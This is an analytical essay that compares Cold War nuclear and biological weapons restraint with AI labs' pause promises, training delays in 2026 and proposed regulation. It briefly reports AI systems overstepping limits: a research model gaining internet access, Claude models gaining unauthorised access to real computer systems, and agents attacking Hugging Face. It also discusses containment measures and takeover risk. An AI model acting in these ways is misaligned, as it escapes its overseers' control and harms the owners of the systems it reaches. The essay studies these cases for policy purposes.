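The AEC asked for advice from the General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists and engineers chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. All eight members at the October meeting opposed an all-out effort to build the Super, even though they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing it within five years. They still wanted more work on battlefield atomic weapons and on "boosted" fission bombs, which burn a little fusion fuel.

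Six members, including Oppenheimer, signed a majority annex opposing the Super unconditionally, mainly because a bomb with no upper limit on its power might become "a weapon of genocide". They used a sufficiency argument to answer people who feared that the Soviet Union would build one anyway. If the Soviet Union used such a bomb, they argued, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with atomic bombs.

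The committee expected a Super to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb but to damage only 20 to 100 times the area. The area a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its energy, and 1,000^(2/3) = 100. The United States had about 170 atomic bombs at the end of 1949, which together could damage less area than two of the largest Supers. The claim of equal effect makes more sense for cities, most of which were small enough for a few atomic bombs to destroy.

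The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a minority annex. They wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build the Super. They thought existing instruments would very probably detect a test even without inspectors, and that the atomic stockpile was enough to retaliate against anyone who broke the pledge. They were making a weaker claim about sufficiency than the majority, because the atomic bombs only had to back up an agreement.

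The AEC split three to two against building the Super. In *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, its chairman, Lilienthal (1949), told Truman that the extra damage Supers could do to the Soviet Union was "not significant". The commissioners agreed that by 1956 a Super programme might not greatly increase the area the United States could destroy, compared with making more fission bombs. One of them, Henry Smyth, added that a decision not to build would be easier to reverse than one to go ahead.

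The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), the heads of the armed services, wrote that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. Strauss (1949), in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, held that the country "must be as completely armed as any possible enemy". The committee's goal of being able to retaliate was close to absolute. Strauss and the Chiefs had the relative goal of not falling behind, so for them no number of atomic bombs could be enough once a Soviet Super was possible.

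Strauss also answered Smyth's point about reversibility. If the United States renounced the bomb and then changed its mind during a crisis, the Soviet Union might take the reversal as a sign of hostile intent. Earlier in November the commissioners had warned that perhaps ten Supers might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, but Strauss reported that studies since then had put the number at many hundreds.

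### Truman's decision

Truman decided to continue work on the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. In a 1982 reconstruction in The New York Review of Books, McGeorge Bundy, later President Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote that Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" His advisers nodded, and he replied that in that case there was no choice. According to the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), the work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy.

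Bundy thought Truman chose correctly between his two options, which were to renounce the hydrogen bomb alone or to build it. Nobody offered him a third, though Fermi and Rabi's pledge could have become a ban on large thermonuclear tests, which each country could have monitored from outside the other's territory. No one asked the two physicists to develop the idea. Secrecy made it more likely that such options would be missed. George Kennan, who was advising the Secretary of State on the decision, didn't know how many atomic bombs his country had. Meanwhile, Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, sent Truman a 5,000-word argument for building the hydrogen bomb and hinted at trouble in Congress if he refused.

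In theory, Truman could have paid for research and decided later whether to build the hydrogen bomb. A paragraph in the recommendation would have explicitly kept that decision open, but Secretary of State Dean Acheson removed it. A few months later, the National Security Council's *NSC 68* acknowledged that a successful test would greatly increase the pressure to stockpile the bomb. Even Oppenheimer changed his position after physicists found a workable design in 1951, largely because he thought the Soviet Union would inevitably build one, according to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*.

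The physicist Herbert York, who had run one of the two US weapons laboratories, compared US and Soviet tests in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. His comparison helps in judging whether the committee was right that atomic bombs were enough. The United States exploded its first true hydrogen bomb, with a yield of 10 megatons (equal to 10 million tons of TNT), in November 1952. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear bomb with a yield of only a few hundred kilotons. The United States had already tested a 500-kiloton pure fission bomb, which the physicist Hans Bethe had proposed as a substitute for the Super. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb of several megatons in November 1955.

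York then considered what would have happened if the United States had waited until the Soviet test of 1953 to start a crash programme. He estimated that it would have had a hydrogen bomb between September 1955 and April 1956, at about the same time as the Soviet Union. A few months either way wouldn't have mattered, because both countries would have needed much longer to produce the weapon in large numbers. York thought it more likely that Soviet scientists would have taken until after 1956 without the American test of 1952, which showed them that a better design existed and may have given them clues through its fallout.

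York thought the delay would have been worth the risk because it would have given Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control than their predecessors, a small chance to prevent the weapon altogether. Bundy found York's technical case persuasive but doubted that any president could have survived the political damage of an apparent Soviet breakthrough. So the committee was probably right about military security, but a president also needed the public and Congress to feel secure.

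### McNamara's standard

By the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs, and the argument was about how many were enough. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense under Kennedy and Johnson, based his answer on *assured destruction*, the ability to absorb a surprise attack and still do unacceptable damage to the attacker. His aides Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith described the standard in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), according to an *Editorial Note* from the State Department's Office of the Historian. American forces had to be able to kill 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry.

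Enthoven and Smith's figures show how much destruction a given number of one-megaton warheads would cause if they reached their targets. The last column is calculated from the deaths in each row and the row before it.

| Warheads delivered | Deaths (millions) | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed | Deaths per added warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 15% | 59% | 370,000 |
| 200 | 52 | 21% | 72% | 150,000 |
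| 400 | 74 | 30% | 76% | 110,000 |
| 800 | 96 | 39% | 77% | 55,000 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 44% | 77% | 33,000 |
| 1,600 | 116 | 47% | 77% | 18,000 |

Two hundred warheads meet the standard. Industrial damage hardly increases after that, and deaths rise more slowly as attackers run out of large cities. McNamara's planners used 400, which left a margin. Quadrupling the force to 1,600 would have destroyed one more percentage point of industry.

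The table measures destruction, but McNamara needed to know what would deter Soviet leaders. In 1959, RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* had argued that they might accept very heavy losses if they expected to lose even more by waiting. The 20 to 25 percent figure was a judgement. William Kaufmann, who had advised McNamara, recalled that it was primarily "a device to try to fend off the Air Force", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*.

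The idea of "enough" limited budgets fairly well. The Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965) shows that the armed services asked for $50.5 billion over five years and McNamara recommended $27.3 billion. He held the Minuteman force, the main land-based missile, at 1,000, and turned down a new bomber, a new interceptor aircraft and a full missile defence system.

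### What the cap left out

McNamara limited the number of Minuteman missiles but not how many warheads each one carried or how accurate they were. The following year, his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* again recommended 1,000 Minutemen, but 400 of them would carry several warheads, each able to hit a different target. So would the new Poseidon missiles on 31 submarines, with 16 missiles on each submarine. Typical loads were three warheads on each of those 400 Minutemen and ten on each Poseidon. With those loads, the same 1,496 missiles could hit 6,760 targets instead of 1,496.

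Part of the reason was that only the amount of destruction was fixed. The number of warheads needed to cause it depended on Soviet forces. If *s* is the share of warheads that survive a first strike, *r* the share that work and *p* the share that get past defences, the United States needs

N = 400 / (*s* × *r* × *p*).

If half survive, 80 percent of those work and all of the working ones get through, N is 1,000. If more accurate Soviet missiles cut the survivors to a quarter and Soviet defences stop half of the working ones, N rises to 4,000. The department's cost estimates also rose with the Soviet threat. It estimated that assured destruction would cost $16.8 billion over ten years against the Soviet forces it thought likely, and $28.5 billion against a larger force with missile defences around 25 cities.

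The department thought the more severe threats were unlikely, but planned for them because of American technical progress. If the Soviet Union copied American advances, including accurate multiple warheads, it could endanger the American deterrent. An AI lab could likewise publish a method that makes its own defences inadequate.

The forces were also far above the minimum by then. In a September 1967 speech quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, McNamara said bombers and missiles on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, averaging over a megaton each. That was more than five times the 400 he considered enough, although many of the 2,200 might not have survived an attack or reached their targets.

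President Richard Nixon called his standard for nuclear forces "sufficiency". The National Security Council's *Criteria for Strategic Sufficiency* (1969) required forces that could deter a surprise attack, give the Soviet Union no reason to strike first in a crisis, and limit the damage from small or accidental attacks. The forces also had to prevent the Soviet Union from causing "significantly more deaths and industrial damage" than it would suffer itself.

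That last requirement explicitly made sufficiency relative to what Soviet forces could do. Suppose American forces could kill 74 million Soviet citizens, as in the 400-warhead row, while Soviet forces could kill 120 million Americans. McNamara would have been satisfied, but under Nixon's rule the United States would have needed more weapons or better protection for its population. If the Soviet Union had adopted the same rule, it would have had to respond whenever the United States gained much of an advantage.

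Nixon's criteria were provisional. The National Security Council (1969) ordered a study, due that October, to consider changing them. Nixon's Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, cut spending on the bomber McNamara had chosen but added $23 million for the larger one McNamara had rejected. The Air Force and the aviation industry had lobbied for the larger bomber for years, according to an article in The New York Review of Books.

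### Three cases of restraint

In November 1969, Nixon ended the US offensive biological weapons programme. He kept research on defences such as vaccines and had the existing weapons destroyed. Biological weapons were slow and unpredictable, and an epidemic could spread to the country that started it. The United States could also deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons. If it developed cheap biological weapons, poorer countries might learn to make them and be able to threaten the United States.

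The Soviet Union joined a 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons but had no inspections, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Russia didn't admit the programme had existed until 1992. The United States never resumed making biological weapons, because it didn't need them to deter the Soviet ones. However, its decision to stop did nothing to prevent a Soviet accident, and a leak of something more contagious could have spread far beyond the Soviet Union.

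Some nuclear states have settled for far fewer weapons than the superpowers had. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967. China kept at most a few hundred for decades, and for much of that time had only about 20 missiles that could reach most of the United States. It seems to have judged that the threat of losing a few cities would deter an attacker. France reduced its force to fewer than 300 warheads after the Cold War, under a principle it calls "strict sufficiency", and Britain relies on keeping one missile submarine at sea. Both are allied with the United States, so they don't rely on their own forces alone for deterrence.

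China's force has since grown to about 600 warheads. Many analysts attribute this partly to worry about American missile defences and precise weapons, which would reduce *p* and *s* in the formula above. Even a country that wants only to threaten a few cities may therefore decide it needs more warheads.

The third case is the 1972 treaty on missile defences, which allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defended sites each, with 100 interceptors per site. A 1974 amendment reduced this to one site each. The Department of Defense's 1965 estimates help explain why such a treaty was possible. A $28.1 billion programme that included defences at 20 cities would have reduced American deaths in a Soviet first strike from 130–135 million to 80–95 million. If the Soviet Union responded with more and better missiles, deaths would rise again to 105–110 million. Each country could therefore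 give up most of its defences with little loss of protection if the other did too.

Satellites could also see the large radars that a national defence system needed, and these took years to build. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers but, like McNamara's cap, left both sides free to put more warheads on each missile. *Overkill Is Not Enough* reports that a few months before the two countries signed this agreement, Laird was asking for a new missile submarine and saw no reason to link the submarine to the talks.

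### What made restraint easier

| Decision | Did "enough" depend on the rival? | Could rivals see a violation? | Main substitute | Who gained from continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb: built | For Truman, yes | Probably, once there was a large test | Large fission bombs | Weapons scientists, armed services |
| US missile numbers: capped, but warheads grew | Partly | Launchers yes, warheads much less easily | More warheads per missile | Armed services, manufacturers |
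| US biological weapons: ended | No | No | Nuclear weapons | A small military programme |
| Small nuclear forces: kept for decades | Partly | Partly | Allies, for Britain and France | Smaller weapons industries |
| Missile defences: limited for 30 years | Yes | Yes | Offensive missiles | Army, manufacturers |

Being able to observe a rival didn't guarantee restraint, though restraint was sometimes possible without it. Truman built the hydrogen bomb even though tests of it were detectable. The United States did without biological weapons even when the Soviet Union's were well hidden. Observation mattered most for missile defences, where each side's safety depended on what the other did.

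A substitute made restraint easier when it served the same purpose with less danger, as nuclear weapons did for deterring biological attack. But a substitute could also defeat the purpose of a limit, as putting more warheads on each missile did for the cap on missiles. A lab that stopped training larger models but kept improving its existing ones through reinforcement learning would be making a similar substitution.

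Biological weapons had the weakest support inside the government and the clearest case for stopping. It's hard to tell which mattered more. Officials may find it easier to say they have enough of a weapon when few people want more of it. Five famous cases can't settle the question, but they suggest that a sufficiency argument needs support from the people who control budgets. McNamara had a good quantitative argument, and the armed services still got far more warheads than his table showed they needed.

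### Where the comparison with AI labs breaks down

Truman could have stopped the whole American hydrogen bomb programme with one order, but the head of an AI lab can stop only that lab while its domestic competitors continue. A government could stop them all, but it would need legal powers over private companies and would face opposition from their investors and customers.

The financial incentives are also different. The AEC told Truman that the Super had no apparent peacetime use, and McNamara saved billions by refusing new weapons. An AI lab that stops may save on training but lose customers. A stronger model can be useful to almost everyone who buys it, so AI has a much broader group of supporters than any weapon had.

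McNamara's curve flattens because the Soviet Union had a limited number of large cities. AI has a comparable list of targets only for narrow goals, such as securing a particular set of hospital programs. For an open-ended goal like scientific progress, a lab may keep finding new uses for each new model even as the gains get smaller.

York's argument for waiting depended on how long it takes to turn a successful test into a large arsenal. A company can deploy a new AI model on thousands of machines within days, so a lab that waits for proof that its rival is ahead may have much less time to respond. A training run also produces no fallout for foreign instruments to detect, although its data centre uses a lot of electricity.

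The biggest difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that the builder of an AI system could lose control of it. Strauss told Truman that the danger of the hydrogen bomb lay "in human behavior", not in its physical nature. Governments had to worry about nuclear accidents and unauthorized use, but a sufficiently capable misaligned AI, unlike a bomb, could make plans of its own, and a country or company that built one first might gain nothing from it.

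This weakens the Chiefs' argument that the United States couldn't let the Soviet Union have the weapon alone, but only for a government that doubts its own control as well as its rival's. A government that trusts its own scientists but not its rival's has more reason to race, like the careful lab with a reckless rival.

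## What AI labs promised about stopping and what they did

AI labs anticipated this problem years before they had systems worth racing over, and several said in advance when they would slow down or stop. Nearly all of these promises are about stopping when systems become dangerous rather than when they are capable enough.

### What the labs said in advance

The oldest promise is in OpenAI's April 2018 Charter. The company worried that late-stage AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The company would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

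This promise comes closest to sufficiency, because OpenAI would accept a careful rival's AGI as good enough for its own goals. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, that means having no enmity towards the rival. But the promise wouldn't limit how capable AI becomes, since OpenAI would then help the rival go further. OpenAI also decides for itself which rivals are careful, and there is no public sign that it has ever found one that qualifies. Until it does, it has a reason to keep building, because it also wrote in the Charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI turns out.

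In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* mentioned the promise again, listing it among the ways the company had tried to give itself good incentives, but added that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. The company published new principles in April 2026, and heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* describes a shift since the Charter towards economic benefits and how to distribute them.

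Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, described a plan to slow down in a 2022 episode of *DeepMind: The Podcast*. As systems came close to AGI, he thought, it might be best to stop pushing their performance and analyse them in minute detail, perhaps even proving mathematically what their limits were. He wanted the world's best minds, such as the mathematician Terence Tao, to help. His reason for pausing was that people wouldn't understand the systems well enough, which makes it an argument from danger. He was describing his own intention, and he gave no threshold for stopping. In January 2026, an interviewer at Davos asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. He said he thought so, which is a much easier promise to make because it depends on everyone else.

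Anthropic's promise was the most specific. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into safety levels, each with its own required safeguards. The company committed to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". The commitment's one exception was an emergency in which someone like a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic announced no pause under this policy in the 29 months the commitment lasted. The policy did lead Anthropic to put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because the company could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons.

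In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally. *Time* magazine reported that under the new policy, the company would delay development if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The promised delay would last only as long as Anthropic's lead, so a lead of a few months wouldn't allow for much.

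Anthropic also began publishing safety goals with target dates. One goal from that February, listed in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug-bounty programme. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it could do this by January 2027, and finished early, in October 2026. So the goals can lead to real safety work, but Anthropic didn't promise to stop scaling if it missed one.

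In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to halt development of any system that reached its "Critical" level of danger until it had worked out adequate safeguards. But it also said "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

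That last condition is easier to meet when rivals are more reckless. If a rival has already released a system that helps people make weapons, a similar system from OpenAI adds less risk than it would have alone. The required safeguards could therefore get weaker as the industry gets more dangerous.

### Models that labs kept back in 2022 and 2023

The early delays affected only the release of models. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research for about a year before selling it. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company explained that it hadn't wanted to speed up progress in AI capabilities. Once the best public models had narrowed the gap with Claude, that reason no longer applied, and Anthropic began to release it. Claude was capable enough for the research Anthropic wanted to do, but the company kept building stronger models.

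OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after more than six months of testing and safety work. According to the GPT-4 system card, the company had also asked expert forecasters how the launch might speed up the AI race. They predicted that a quieter launch would reduce the acceleration, and so would waiting another six months, which OpenAI did not do.

Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but had not released it to the general public. In December, Google executives told staff that a company of its size had more reputation to lose than a start-up if a chatbot gave wrong answers. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public less than four months after ChatGPT's launch.

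All three companies kept developing stronger models while they waited. Such a delay can give people time to test a model, but it ends when waiting would put the company at a disadvantage to a rival.

### The pauses of 2026

By the summer of 2026 labs were also interrupting training. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. Axios reported the pause and a plan to rewrite the company's safety rules. From 20 September to 1 October OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the changes the company made before resuming. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

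These pauses totaled about three and a half weeks. OpenAI did switch something off, but it did so to fix its safeguards and then continue. It did not base its explanation on how useful its models already were.

In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a mistake in an outside company's test environment left them connected to the internet. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic changed its security and alignment practices in response.

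Anthropic's largest delay came later. On 30 November, eleven days after a stock-market debut that had raised $81 billion, Amodei announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted to improve security and the model's alignment. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei denied that any particular incident had caused the delay and said the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

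The announcement included several other steps:

- Anthropic won't use a new frontier model for research on improving later models during the first 14 days after training it. The company calls this an experiment.
- It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, gives the reason as letting safety measures keep up with development.
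- It has limited the use of one frontier model inside the company until it has tested the model further.
- Several senior leaders are among the staff it is moving from building models to safety and security work, Nolan reports.

Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. But smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects this to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

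One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't easily check this. Another commenter thought faking such a public claim would be risky, because an employee would probably expose it. The staff transfers are harder to explain as part of a normal training cycle, since the company is giving up some of the people who improve its models.

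### Amodei's reasons for slowing down but not stopping

Amodei's two essays are the fullest public account of why the head of a frontier lab would slow down but refuse to stop. In the September essay, he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was his alarm at the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He thought that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults might use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

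He also explained why he hadn't favoured slowing down when people first proposed it in 2023. Models then were too weak to deceive or attack anyone coherently, so researchers would have had little to study. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, he wrote, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong.

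Amodei came closer than any other lab leader to saying that present AI is enough. He thinks present models are capable enough to make a year or two of alignment research very valuable. If he is right, a lab could learn a lot before it needed a stronger model. But he wants the research so that labs can build stronger AI safely, and he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

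In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely.

The argument about authoritarian states challenges the durability premise. It is a serious objection to one lab or country stopping for good, but a weaker one to an agreement that includes China. The benefits challenge the premise about level, because Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and if that takes stronger models, present ones aren't enough for his goal. His belief that people can build AI safely answers only the argument from danger.

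Amodei added that if Anthropic ever came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop". Like the 2023 policy, this is a promise to stop because of danger, but it is vaguer. The 2023 policy listed required safeguards, while the new promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, and they have strong incentives to believe that they can continue.

Anthropic has kept at least one of the promises in the September essay. Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, whether or not other labs did, and by November it had begun working with them. He also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks this is sometimes true and sometimes not.

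### How much time the steps gain

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" for companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. But Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though they think their model slightly underestimates the effect.

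The two claims are about different things. The next large model may well arrive several weeks late, but Anthropic's researchers can still look for better algorithms, run smaller experiments and put existing models through more reinforcement learning in the meantime. Kaplan's figures show that models with similar pretraining can differ a lot in capability, so much of the progress towards dangerous systems doesn't have to wait for the next pretraining run.

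If Lifland's estimate is right, it also means Anthropic gave up less than it seems. A delay that postpones dangerous capabilities by three days sets the company back only about three days in the race to reach them, although Anthropic could lose more in sales.

The 14-day wait has a larger modelled effect because the lab would repeat it with every new frontier model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate how long such waits would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). The table compares their results with Lifland's.

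| Wait after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months, for 60–90 days | 3.5–5 months, for 60–90 days | 126 days |

The delays are short because a lab doesn't stop work during the wait. As Gould and Bostock point out, research carries on with the best model the lab is already using, which is only slightly behind the new one. Suppose a new model makes research *k* times as fast as the old one did, and the lab waits *W* days before using it. The lab then loses

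*W* × (1 − 1/*k*) days.

If the new model makes research 10 percent faster, a 14-day wait sets research back by 1.3 days. If it makes research 50 percent faster, the same wait sets research back by 4.7 days, and six such waits set it back by 28 days. Six 60-day waits at the same speedup would set it back by 120 days. These totals are close to Gould and Bostock's, although their model is far more detailed.

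The formula also helps explain why the figures in the table differ. Superintelligence comes later than the automation of AI research, so the lab goes through more waits before reaching it and loses more days in total. The two sets of figures are consistent, but they don't independently confirm each other, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. If that model is wrong about how much AI speeds up research, both sets of figures are wrong.

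Lifland's figures are medians of very wide ranges. He also assumes that the 60-to-90-day wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, but Anthropic's wait covers only models that advance the frontier. A lab could avoid most of the delay by releasing many small upgrades and counting none of them as an advance. If only Anthropic waits, a rival may build the dangerous system first, and the world would gain even less time.

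None of the waits comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. A 60-day wait would give about a third of a year. Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15 percent of a company's computing power would give about a year. In their example, a company spends 64 percent of its computing power on that research, so the cap would cut that share by more than three-quarters. They still think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover.

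elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine a cap with a waiting period, because the cap slows research immediately and the wait has more effect in the long run. They also consider a "freeze", under which a lab picks a capability level and never uses models above it for AI research. This is closer to a sufficiency argument than anything Anthropic has adopted, since the lab would have to treat some level of AI as enough for its own research.

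A delay can have benefits that its length in days doesn't measure. If six weeks of security work stops someone from stealing the next model, Anthropic could preserve months of lead time by giving up a few days. Lifland also sees value in a lab practising a waiting period before it needs a longer one.

### What the critics want instead

Häggström, who compared AI development to driving in fog, thought Amodei's September proposal was like slowing from 90 to 50 km/h. After reading the November essay, he decided 85 km/h would have been more accurate. He assumed Anthropic would build six more generations of Claude before it lost the ability to stop its AI, and that no progress would happen during each 14-day wait. That would give people 84 more days. His assumption about progress is generous to Anthropic, and his total is more than twice Gould and Bostock's 37 days.

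Häggström's main objection is moral. He thinks people on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever their competitors do. Amodei wants other labs to accept the 60-to-90-day wait too, and Häggström criticises him for not adopting it alone. Häggström supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), which Alexander has argued against and which Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, have defended. Häggström's principle is hard to reject if stopping would delay the disaster, but people who make the replacement argument deny that it would.

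Shortly before the delay, on 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, its signers complained that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's February decision to drop its commitment to pause. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, along with some people who want AI to develop faster. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

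The steps Amodei announced twelve days later address only part of this criticism. The 14-day wait applies to self-improvement, but Anthropic calls it an experiment and can end it. The pretraining delay shows that the company will sometimes wait voluntarily, but the commitment it dropped in February was meant to let outsiders know in advance when it would have to wait.

Lifland welcomes the new steps but thinks the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. A pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious about negotiating. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race to superintelligence, he would have American labs resume, as slowly as they could without losing. His argument, too, is based on danger, because he wants to prevent existentially dangerous AI from being built until people know with high confidence how to build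 it safely.

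## Agreements that could hold a capability ceiling in place

Leading developers could each promise, as Anthropic has, to slow down if the others verifiably do the same. This is the simplest agreement that could make stopping practical, because it needs no law or treaty.

The two-lab game shows how quickly the labs would have to catch cheating. Each lab expects 45 if both stop, 76.5 while it builds alone and 40 once both are building. Suppose these payoffs accrue evenly over a year, and the honest lab resumes building as soon as it catches the other. If that takes a share *x* of the year, the cheater expects

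76.5*x* + 40(1 − *x*),

which is more than 45 when *x* is above 14 percent. The promises therefore hold if each lab can detect cheating and respond within about 50 days. The real limit is probably shorter, because a cheater would keep some of the lead it had gained.

### The antitrust problem

Competing companies may not be free to make such promises. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). Most of the alleged coordination happened in public on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and the other companies' leaders endorsed it.

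The subscribers don't object to a lab slowing down on its own. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they don't object to labs asking Congress or the White House for regulation either. American antitrust law similarly allows rivals to make the same choice independently and to lobby together for a law, but an agreement to compete less can be illegal even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings.

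A verified mutual pause would clearly count as an agreement under antitrust law, though a few public endorsements may not, so the promises most likely to work are also the most exposed to a lawsuit. Amodei wrote in his essay that it would help if the government mediated talks between labs "or at least" enabled them. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could make it safer for labs to share security research, but it would probably do less for a joint limit on capability, which restricts competition much more directly.

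### What a national law could require

If the government sets the limit, the labs don't have to agree on one. In the two-lab game, a law has to lower the expected payoff from continuing by more than 31.5 to make stopping the better choice. If regulators catch 90 percent of violations, the penalty has to be more than 31.5 / 0.9 = 35, which is over a third of AI's total value in the game. Fines that large are rare, so a regulator would do better to block a forbidden training run than to punish the lab afterwards.

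Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait could become a legal requirement for every lab, lasting 60 to 90 days or the nine months that Lifland and colleagues suggest. A long wait would gain some time and postpone the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its aims.

Lifland and colleagues' limits on computing power leave little room for secret research. If a company must use 70 percent of its computing power to serve outside users and 25 percent for published safety work, only 5 percent is left for everything else. Auditors inside the company would check that it had published the code and results of its safety work, and wouldn't have to decide which projects count as safety work. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would therefore be giving that research to its rivals.

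Their preferred long-term rule is a limit on risk, but it depends on subjective judgements that an incompetent or malicious government could abuse. The level of the limit also matters a lot, since their example of 1 percent a month for each company would allow five companies together to create a 45 percent chance of catastrophe within a year.

All these rules slow capability growth without setting a ceiling. A stopgap pause would set one, for example by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run existing models. Lifland and colleagues, who propose the pause, think the US government could impose it with almost no preparation.

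Congress is considering weaker measures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but wouldn't by itself stop the company from training the model and using it internally. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

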